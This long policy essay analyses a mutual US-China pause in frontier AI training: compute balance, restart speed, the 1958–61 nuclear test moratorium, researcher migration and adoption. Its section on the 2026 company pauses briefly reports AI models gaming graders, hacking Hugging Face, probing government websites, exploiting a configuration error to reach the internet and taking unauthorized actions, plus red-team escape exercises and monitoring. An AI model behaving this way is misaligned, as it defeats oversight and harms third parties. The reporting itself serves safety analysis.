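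A reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks leaving software research unrestricted is more dangerous than leaving chips unrestricted, because someone might discover a method that learns from far less data, and capability would then rise suddenly without any new chips. But restricting software research would require the two governments to agree on which research was acceptable, which is much harder than counting chips. Both are good objections, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one supporter of restricting chips would even destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. This person expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years.

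The choice would greatly affect the balance between the two countries. In Plan A, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, so the ratio drops from 10:1 to less than 2:1. By the rule of thumb for comparing countries, the United States would lose 10 to 18 months, which is more than its current lead. It would also lose its advantage in methods, because companies would have to publish their algorithms. Forethought worries that China would be in a much stronger position to win a race if the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the new data centers.

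A freeze on chips would keep the ratio near 10 to 1, although Chinese companies could still catch up in algorithms. The United States would find that version easier to accept, and China would have less reason to sign it.

### What a head start would be worth

If both countries resumed on the same day after the same growth in compute, neither would gain on the other, because the overhang would multiply each country's effective compute by the same factor. If one country finished its first run earlier, it would benefit from the whole jump until the other caught up.

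If the US had a six-month lead, which is 7 points at the usual pace, the first American run after a two-year total halt would add 10 to 15 points at the more plausible rates of chip growth. The first Chinese run would add 9 to 15.

| Who finishes three months earlier | Gap until the other side finishes |
|---|---|
| An American company | United States ahead by 17–22 points |
| A Chinese company | China ahead by 2–8 points |

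Before the pause, releasing a model three months earlier gave a lead of only about 3.5 points. The trailing country could overtake in this way only if its first run recovered more progress than the leader's advantage. Against a six-month lead, that would take a pause of about 11 months if available compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 18 months if chip purchases stayed flat, so a six-month pause would be too short in either case. If the agreement had instead capped models at the American level, China's models might already have caught up, and whichever country finished first would lead by the full jump.

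The stronger model would also help its owner's researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 9% more research productivity per point. At that rate, an extra 10 to 15 points would make the researchers 2.4 to 3.6 times as productive, so three months of exclusive use could produce as much research as 7 to 11 months at the old pace. Much of that advantage would disappear if the other side soon finished a similar model, but some of the new methods might stay secret.

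Faster research would also make the same capability lead last less time. If progress were four times as fast, China could close the 7-point gap in about six weeks instead of six months. An American company that spent three months testing a model before using it would still be ahead at the old pace but would fall behind at the new one.

A head start in time would become more valuable for the same reason. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips available before a pause, and one country begins six months before the other. Without a pause, the first country would be halfway through when its rival began. After a two-year pause in which compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the explosion would take about three to five months by the two estimates of m, so the first country would finish before the second started. A government that suspected its rival was preparing to resume would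 have a strong reason to go first, even if it preferred that both keep waiting.

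## How quickly each side could restart

Better preparation could easily give one country a three-month head start after a pause, which could decide which country had the strongest model. A developer that had kept its chips, code and staff ready could begin a frontier training run within a week or two, while one that had not might need four months or more, even if it had plenty of chips.

### What a frontier run needs

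To restart training, a developer has to take a large block of chips away from inference. Loading training software onto them takes hours, but customers may have months-long contracts to use the chips. The chips also need fast links to each other, because they exchange results at every step of training. If the agreement had required engineers to slow those links, or to modify the hardware so it could only do inference, they would have to undo that work first.

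Stored pretraining text needs little upkeep. Reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks and their tools and graders, need more. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system behind them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use and had to certify each repaired one before using it in another run. Anthropic did this work with a full staff and recently made tasks, so a company restarting after a long halt should expect to need at least a month.

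Training code is hard to test without training. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Engineers need software that detects each failure and resumes training, and they can only be sure it works at full scale by running it on the whole cluster. Inspectors would struggle to tell such a test from real training.

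A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training can continue. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its graders, returned to a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared, and lost only three days of training. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so one for a trillion-parameter model would fit on one large hard drive. Both countries could therefore keep their checkpoints, openly or secretly. If a pause interrupted a 90-day training run on day 60, the developer could finish the model 30 days after the restart, while a rival that had just begun would need almost the full 90.

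The team has to include people who have recently managed a run of this size, and some of them would leave during a long pause.

| Requirement | Time if kept ready | Time if not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips free of customers | Hours to days | 1–3 months, or until contracts end |
| Fast links between chips | None | Weeks to months |
| Data and tasks | Days | 1–2 months |
| Code tested at full size | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 months |
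| Checkpoint | Hours | Months of repeated pretraining |
| Experienced team | Days | Months |

These times are rough estimates. A developer can do most of the work in parallel, but full-size tests have to wait for the chips and the links:

restart time = longest of the parallel steps + time for full-size tests

If one country needs a week to free its chips and another week for tests, it can start training after two weeks. If the other needs three months to free its chips and six weeks for tests, it can start after four and a half months. With three months of training each, their first new models would arrive four months apart, a gap equal to the low end of the current American lead.

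A ceiling on training would keep nearly everything ready for a restart, because teams would still be training models up to the permitted size. A total halt would let the code and the teams' skills decay. A rule that allowed companies to use their chips only to serve customers would also let them decay, and the chips would have to be taken off that work before training could resume.

### The two countries compared

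Restarting would be technically easier for American companies. The largest American cluster is probably about 5% of the national chip stock, but it equals nearly half of China's total stock. One company could therefore start a very large training run by freeing a single site, while almost all other American chips kept serving customers.

A Chinese developer that combined several sites to match that run would also have to train on a mix of chips. In ordinary training, every chip finishes its part of a step before any chip begins the next, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. If half the chips are twice as fast as the others and all get equal work, the cluster loses a third of its potential speed. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software, and no one could test the combination at scale during a total halt. DeepSeek's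 failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that getting the combination to work could take months. A Chinese developer in a hurry would probably use only Nvidia chips and accept a smaller run.

The United States would have untested hardware too. If both countries kept adding chips at the 2026 rate for two years, about 55% of the American stock and 47% of the Chinese stock would have been installed during the pause and never used for frontier training. Most of the new American chips would run Nvidia's or Google's mature software, so problems would be quicker to fix.

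Contracts are a bigger obstacle in the United States, where companies would have spent the pause selling their former training capacity. They could prepare by selling some of it under contracts that let them take it back. Amazon already sells discounted "spot" capacity that it can reclaim with two minutes' notice. A company that sold one large cluster this way would give up some revenue but could restart training at once, which it couldn't do if it had promised the chips to hospitals and banks for three years.

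Both governments could override such contracts. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make companies put national defense orders ahead of other business, and protects them from damages if they break a contract to comply. Companies could still challenge an order in court. China's 2010 mobilization law allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency, and Beijing can often get companies to comply without invoking a law, as it did when it told them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The Chinese government could probably gather chips from several owners faster than the US government could. Engineers in either country would still have to make chips in different cities work as one cluster.

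### The company pauses of 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide the only direct evidence of how frontier developers restart. All of them were partial.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
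| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still stopped on August 31 |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most capable models | About a week |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each job separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. Smaller training runs continued throughout.

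The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference adds roughly 20% to the compute that inference uses. In a reinforcement learning run where generating attempts takes 80% of the compute, that would add 16% to the total. A country that skipped such monitoring after a pause would avoid that extra compute, but the saving is small compared with a tenfold difference in chips. Skipping the job-by-job review might save it more time.

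OpenAI's second halt was shorter, lasting only a few days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced it around September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and reports that training resumed on October 1. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found.

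Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer but kept most kinds going. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that it used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which models work. In the spring, the company had already moved about 150 product engineers and some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team could return only when it met set criteria, and most had returned by early summer, two or three months later.

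The November delay was different because no incident caused it. Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the 4-to-8-month lead. The national lead would shrink by less, because only one company delayed.

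A six-week pause may also set a lab back by less than six weeks if its chips and researchers have other useful work. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a pretense. Both could be partly right, because a lab can pause sincerely and still make good use of the time.

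These cases probably understate how long a national restart would take. The companies kept their clusters, staff and smaller runs, didn't have to recover skills that had gone unused for a year, and could resume once they were satisfied, without another government's consent. But they spent most of the time on new safeguards, which a country in a hurry might skip. The cases are better evidence about a short pause. They suggest that a developer with everything in place can restart in days but may take weeks to bring back every job.

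### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The closest precedent for a longer halt between rival countries is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. In August of that year President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made the same offer. The countries hurried to test before the deadline, and the United States carried out 77 tests that year, up from 32 in 1957. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

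The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 had no signed treaty and no inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Weapons research continued. The Los Alamos laboratory carried out dozens of experiments, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Soviet designers kept working on weapons they could not yet test. On July 10, 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told leading weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, without success.

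Moscow announced at the end of August that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested on September 1. It ran more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, from a 50-megaton bomb dropped on October 30. Sakharov's colleagues had prepared that bomb in under four months, helped by parts left over from a shelved 1950s project.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first, a small one of under 3 kilotons, took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests required ships, aircraft, instruments and a site in the Pacific, and Kennedy had to negotiate with Britain to use Christmas Island. The first atmospheric test came on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Some of the delay was political, because Kennedy was reluctant and did not announce preparations until November 2, but the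 preparations still took nearly six months from then.

In a speech in March 1962, Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected another moratorium during which the United States would stay prepared, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen.

A year later the United States adopted a readiness program anyway. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and American military chiefs made their support depend on four safeguards: continuing underground tests, maintaining strong laboratories, staying able to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and getting better at detecting other countries' tests. To stay ready for atmospheric testing, the government kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and equipped aircraft with instruments, and crews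 rehearsed. Scientists also used the aircraft to observe solar eclipses, which gave them a reason to stay in practice. The program lasted into the 1970s.

It avoided Kennedy's objection because underground tests were still legal and gave the laboratories real work. After the United States also stopped underground tests in 1992, the government aimed only to be able to resume testing within two to three years.

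### Readiness during an AI pause

The moratorium suggests that the country that chooses the restart date gains most, because it can prepare while its rival still expects the halt to last. China could prepare in secret more easily than the United States, because American preparations would involve several companies, their customers and thousands of employees, some of whom would probably talk. The case also shows that small activities resume much sooner than large ones. A developer could likewise resume reinforcement learning on an existing model well before it was ready to pretrain a new one.

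The comparison with nuclear testing is less reliable for judging how much harm a late start would do. By 1962 each side already had enough weapons to deter the other, and the United States, which was still ahead, carried out 96 tests that year. Its slow restart did little lasting harm. A new AI model is useful as soon as it is trained and can speed up research on the next one, so an eight-month delay would matter far more. A training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so the slower side might lose weeks before it began to prepare.

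On the other hand, AI clusters would decay less than an empty test site, because engineers would keep them running for customers. A readiness program could therefore be fairly cheap. The United States could contract for the use of one large cluster at short notice, store checkpoints, and, if the agreement allowed it, pay an experienced team to train small models for safety research. The two governments could also allow each other an occasional full-size training run as a rehearsal, with inspectors checking that engineers deleted the resulting model.

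With such a program on both sides, each country could probably restart within a month, and the United States would have the full benefit of its advantage in large clusters. Without one, restarting after a halt of a year or two seems more likely to take two to five months, though a Chinese government that had prepared secretly could avoid most of that delay.

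## Researchers who leave, stay or change fields

During a long pause, AI companies would lose some of the experienced people they need to restart quickly. But if the pause bound both countries, few researchers would have a professional reason to move between them, because neither could offer work on training frontier models. Researchers returning to China would probably shift the balance only slightly, unless they included some of the few people who know how American companies built their best models.

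### What a training team knows

Frontier training takes some skill that engineers can't fully write down. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while working on OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss shot up, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Reading the log won't teach a newcomer to tell a spike in the loss that will pass from one that will ruin the run. Engineers learn that by watching many runs, usually beside someone more experienced.

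The skill fades during a halt because people leave, those who stay get out of practice, and new chips make some of their knowledge obsolete. Departures alone could do a lot of damage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a run depends on 20 specialties, that three people at the company know each one, and that each person has a chance d of leaving in any year. After T years, the chance that the company has lost at least one specialty completely is

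1 − [1 − (1 − (1 − d)^T)³]^20

With three people per specialty, the chance that a company loses everyone in at least one specialty over two years is 35% if 15% of the staff leave each year, and 94% if 30% do. Having six people per specialty would lower the 94% to 30%, so a company could protect itself fairly well by teaching more people each job before the pause.

The United States once lost the ability to make a nuclear weapons material in this way. It stopped making Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, around 1989 and needed more about a decade later. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Solving the production problems cost $69 million and contributed to a delay of about a year. Staff at Los Alamos later explained that the original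 process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the original makers had not known this, so even perfect interviews with them would not have revealed it.

AI companies are unlikely to lose a skill completely in two years, since most of the people who had it would still be working in the field. Where they would be working is harder to predict.

### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

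Most of the data cover researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, began tracking them in 2019, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough measure of origin. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, and The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a smaller sample. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked some of the people in the 2019 sample in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart studied DeepSeek's staff for the Hoover Institution in June 2026.

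| Study | Sample and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 authors of 175 random NeurIPS papers, traced through LinkedIn and personal websites | 59% worked at US institutions, 11% at Chinese ones |
| Carnegie Endowment | Over 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 41% work in China, 34% in the US |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 random NeurIPS 2025 papers | 37% work at Chinese organizations, 32% at American ones |
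| Sheehan and Zhuang | The 100 people in the 2019 sample with Chinese first degrees and US affiliations | In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese ones and 3 elsewhere |
| Hoover Institution | 356 authors of seven DeepSeek papers, 271 with known affiliations | 53.5% had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions |

The Carnegie sample relies on career histories that researchers themselves enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission site, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 46% for the United States and 27% for China. (Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% and 28% for the same year, so differences of a few points mean little.)

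China's rise owes more to researchers who never left than to those who came back. In the Carnegie data, 57% of researchers took their first degree in China, and 69% of that group now work there, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang also report a 30-to-1 ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin researchers in China, which some news stories have misread as a measure of returnees.

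NeurIPS data probably make China look stronger in frontier training than it is. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive companies that publish little. In the DeepSeek study, 70.3% of authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, but this can't be treated as a general rate of return because everyone in the sample had written papers for a Chinese company. The study is better evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory can recruit most of its staff at home.

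Chinese researchers who had established themselves in the United States by 2019 have mostly stayed, but younger ones seem less likely to. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, The Economist found that 28% worked in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The NeurIPS data may not yet reflect this decline because, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes, many of those researchers chose where to study or work several years ago.

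### Where people would go

Most teams would stay together under a ceiling on training, but a total halt would leave pretraining specialists without their main job. Many could move to work on inference or to safety research, which needs people who understand how training shapes a model.

Companies that build products on existing models would want to hire training engineers, but an engineer who spent two years on hospital software would lose much of their skill at training models. Engineers who write low-level code could move into chip design or chip software. China has more to gain from such moves because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

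Others would found start-ups. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining or founding a competitor, so a whole team can leave together. Chinese law lets employers enforce such agreements for up to two years if they pay compensation, and that period could cover an entire pause. A researcher who joins a start-up in the same city is easy to hire back, but a country loses much more of its ability to restart when people move abroad.

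Third countries could also attract researchers if the agreement bound only the United States and China. South Korea's KAIST already ranks third among institutions in the Carnegie study, and two Singaporean universities are in the top 20. But to offer frontier training, such a country would need an enormous number of chips. American companies design most of these chips, and Washington can block their export.

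### How each country holds its researchers

American AI companies retain employees mainly with shares that vest in installments, typically over four years. A hypothetical researcher with a $500,000 salary and a $4 million share grant would give up $3 million by leaving after one year. If a halt halved the share price, the researcher would give up only $1.5 million, and an offer from another company would become more tempting. The employer could make up the difference by granting extra shares, but this would dilute its other shareholders. Chinese AI and chip companies also use shares to retain engineers, according to Stan, and a halt could lower the value of those shares too.

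State recruitment programs don't depend on share prices. China's Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. The hypothetical researcher would still earn ten times that, $1 million a year, after the share price fell, so the program would attract few people for the money alone. The early-career returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned family, interesting work and a strong job market. A mutual halt wouldn't affect the family reasons but would weaken the other two, at least for people who wanted to train frontier models.

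Immigration rules could push foreign researchers out of the United States faster than falling pay would. A researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Mass layoffs would put hundreds of people under that deadline at once, while other laboratories were cutting the same kinds of jobs. Companies could avoid this by keeping their researchers and giving them other work.

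Hiring researchers back from abroad could be expensive. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging employers $103,265 for each petition that counts toward the annual visa cap. Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee exceeding 100,000 USD on new grounds* (2026) reports that universities and some nonprofit and government research organizations would be exempt, and that courts had struck down an earlier $100,000 charge. The exemption would make universities a natural place for foreign researchers to work during a pause. But a company that later hired a foreign graduate who had worked only at a university might have to pay the fee. The richest laboratories could easily afford it, while a start-up might not be able to.

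China restricts departures more directly. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such limits would work as well during a pause as they do now. They also give Chinese researchers in California a reason not to go home, since they might not be able to leave again. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that Beijing has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered them generous grants.

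US and Chinese restrictions slow the spread of tacit skill. Li, a researcher at the Singaporean institute RSIS, expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). During a pause, this slower spread would mostly protect the United States, which has more unpublished methods to lose.

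A halt would also take away the reason many people joined a frontier laboratory. A disappointed researcher could move to Beijing and continue the work if only the United States stopped, but a mutual halt would ban it there too. Many employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", so some researchers would also support the halt.

### Would returning researchers favor China?

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample implies that a little over 3% of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States move to Chinese institutions in a typical two-year period. If a two-year halt tripled that rate, about 10% would move. By The Economist's count, people with Chinese first degrees make up about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions, or about 12% of all authors in the Carnegie sample. The table applies different return rates to that group.

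| Share who return to China | Working in the US | Working in China | Chinese researchers per American-based one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 41% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 33% | 42% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |

Even the change in the last row is smaller than the one between 2022 and 2025, when the American share fell by 12 points without a pause. The number of researchers would matter more than usual if a halt also stopped experiments. In the earlier model of research effort, where compute and labor can partly replace each other, the remaining effort would then be proportional to the number of researchers. That would give China the advantage, but mostly because of people who already work there.

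Averages can hide the effect of one exceptional person. The ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. During a total halt, a returnee's knowledge of American methods, like a stolen model, would stay valuable for longer. An American laboratory would worry far more about a dozen people who had led recent training runs returning to China than about losing a hundred typical NeurIPS authors.

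American companies might be able to keep such people busy for two years without training, since the American weapons laboratories kept their core staff for far longer without nuclear tests. After the last American test in September 1992, the government asked the laboratories to show, without exploding any warheads, that the aging ones would still work. It spent about $4.5 billion a year on the program, including supercomputers and a giant laser. Designers had difficult work and secure jobs, and the laboratories still assess the stockpile every year. But skills that nobody practiced, such as making the warhead material Fogbank, disappeared.

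In the 1990s, Russia's weapons scientists often received their wages months late. From 1994 the United States, the European Union and Japan paid many of them to do civilian research through a center in Moscow. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing. The survey measured only intentions, and grant recipients may already have differed from other scientists. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people with paid, interesting work are less likely to leave.

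AI researchers are harder to retain than weapons designers, who need security clearances and have few other employers. But AI companies would still have customers during a pause, and researchers would have plenty of difficult problems to work on in inference and safety. Anthropic's reassignments in 2026 suggest that a company can move more than a hundred technical staff to such work at short notice, though they provide little evidence about whether it could keep them there for two years.

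As long as companies avoid mass layoffs, the United States is therefore more likely to keep its researchers than China is to gain a large number of them. Washington could reduce the risk of losing them at little cost by giving researchers who lose their jobs in a pause a year, instead of 60 days, to find new ones.

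## Adoption of existing AI during the pause

Many of the researchers who stayed at AI companies during a pause would help customers use existing models. RAND (2026) divides the competition over AI into five races, including one to build artificial general intelligence, one for military power and one to adopt AI across the economy. A training pause would stop only the first. In a pause of a year or two, wider adoption would probably favor the United States in office work and China in factories, but it would do little to change which country could train the stronger model afterwards.

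### How adoption raises national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the best-known theory of why adoption matters. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, can improve almost every industry. In his account, the large gains come when ordinary companies adopt it and reorganize their work around it. Productivity then rises across the economy, and decades of faster growth pay for influence and military strength.

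In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding gives electricity as an example. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States was using it more widely than anyone else. Even in the United States, productivity did not rise until four decades after the first dynamo, because companies first needed other inventions, such as steam turbines.

If training stopped, neither country could pull ahead by inventing better models, so the theory implies that the country better at spreading existing ones would gain. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion, then averaged each country's world rankings in each group.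 China's average rank was close to that of the United States in innovation (13.8 against 11.9) but far behind in diffusion (47.2 against 26.9).

Parts of that testimony are out of date. Ding described Chinese companies as slow to install industrial robots and Chinese language models as years behind. China now has five times as many factory robots as the United States, and its models are months behind. The point about cloud computing has held up better. In 2018, American companies' cloud adoption rate was more than double that of Chinese companies, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* still counts low cloud adoption among China's weaknesses. Many companies use AI models through the cloud, so low cloud adoption slows AI adoption.

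Ding expects the race to last decades, so under the theory a pause of one or two years would shift the balance only slightly. It is also mainly a theory of economic growth, and Ding told the senators that it applies less to military power.

Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting weaker models for now and putting them into robots, drones and factories before the United States does. A total halt would help this strategy by keeping American models from improving. The strategy would fail if a stronger model could do something decisive that a weaker one couldn't, but a halt would also delay such a model.

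### How many companies and workers use AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that had rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace it would reach about 41% after two more years, but some of the growth probably came from better models and would slow during a pause.

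Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them for the Federal Reserve. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) includes payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

| What is counted | Date | Share | Source |
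|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that recently used AI | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Firms that recently used AI, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |

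Allen attributes most of the spread to firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest firms use AI most and employ most of the workforce. But weighting the Census answers by employment raised the figure only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Two of Allen's other explanations probably matter too. Businesses answering the Census may leave out trivial uses, and executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

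Most companies' use of AI is still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Companies could therefore get much more out of existing models during a pause.

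Surveys that compare the two countries contradict each other. CSIS collects three:

| Survey | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use in business | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

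China has far more people, so Microsoft's percentages still imply more users there, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. Productivity depends more on the share of people using AI, while the amount of data users generate depends more on their total number. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, for example in ports, power grids and hospitals. The surveys don't support a lead that large across the whole economy, but it is plausible in manufacturing.

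### Factories and armed forces

China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. The gap overstates China's lead in AI, because many factory robots repeat programmed movements without any AI model, and China has several times as many factory workers. Still, a factory that has robots and engineers to maintain them can probably add AI more easily than one with neither.

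The Chinese government promotes adoption through AI Plus, a program to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and public services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are vague enough that officials might meet them largely with phones with built-in chatbots. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the program could accelerate social unrest, which might lead Beijing to slow it down.

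Humanoid robots are another priority. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 of them in 2025, and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. American companies have some of the best AI models for robots but may struggle to build the machines in such numbers. A total halt would stop both countries from training better robot models unless it exempted small specialized ones, but China could keep building robots and recording data.

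There is much less evidence about military use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These tenders and contracts show that both armed forces want the models, but not how well their units use them. Ding notes that a military can field a system first and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches.

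### Chips for running models

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute of another can run about ten times as many AI systems, even if the two countries' models are equally good. To show how fast this capacity is growing, Chan reports that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years.

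A country's inference capacity is

K × i × e

where K is its chip stock, i the share of chips used for inference, and e the amount of output per chip. If a pause required all compute to serve customers, i would rise to 1 in both countries. Suppose that the United States has 10 units of compute and had been using half of them for inference, while China has 1 unit and had been using 30%. American capacity would rise from 5 to 10 and Chinese capacity from 0.3 to 1. The American advantage would fall from 17 to 1 to 10 to 1, but the gap would almost double, from 4.7 units to 9.

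The extra capacity is more useful for some tasks than others. Airbnb's customer service assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. If each exchange takes 2,000 tokens and one chip generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, two chips can handle the average load. A programming agent that writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours produces 1.4 million tokens, so about 110 such agents would use as much compute as Airbnb's assistant. China has more than enough chips for customer service but would run short much sooner if millions of engineers each ran several agents. The American compute advantage would therefore matter most in software, research and cybersecurity, and least in factories, where small models can often run on a chip inside the machine.

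Chinese companies also get more out of each chip. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory a model needs by three quarters, though Chan notes that very low precision can make the model less accurate. American developers use similar methods, so these narrow the gap only where Chinese companies apply them better.

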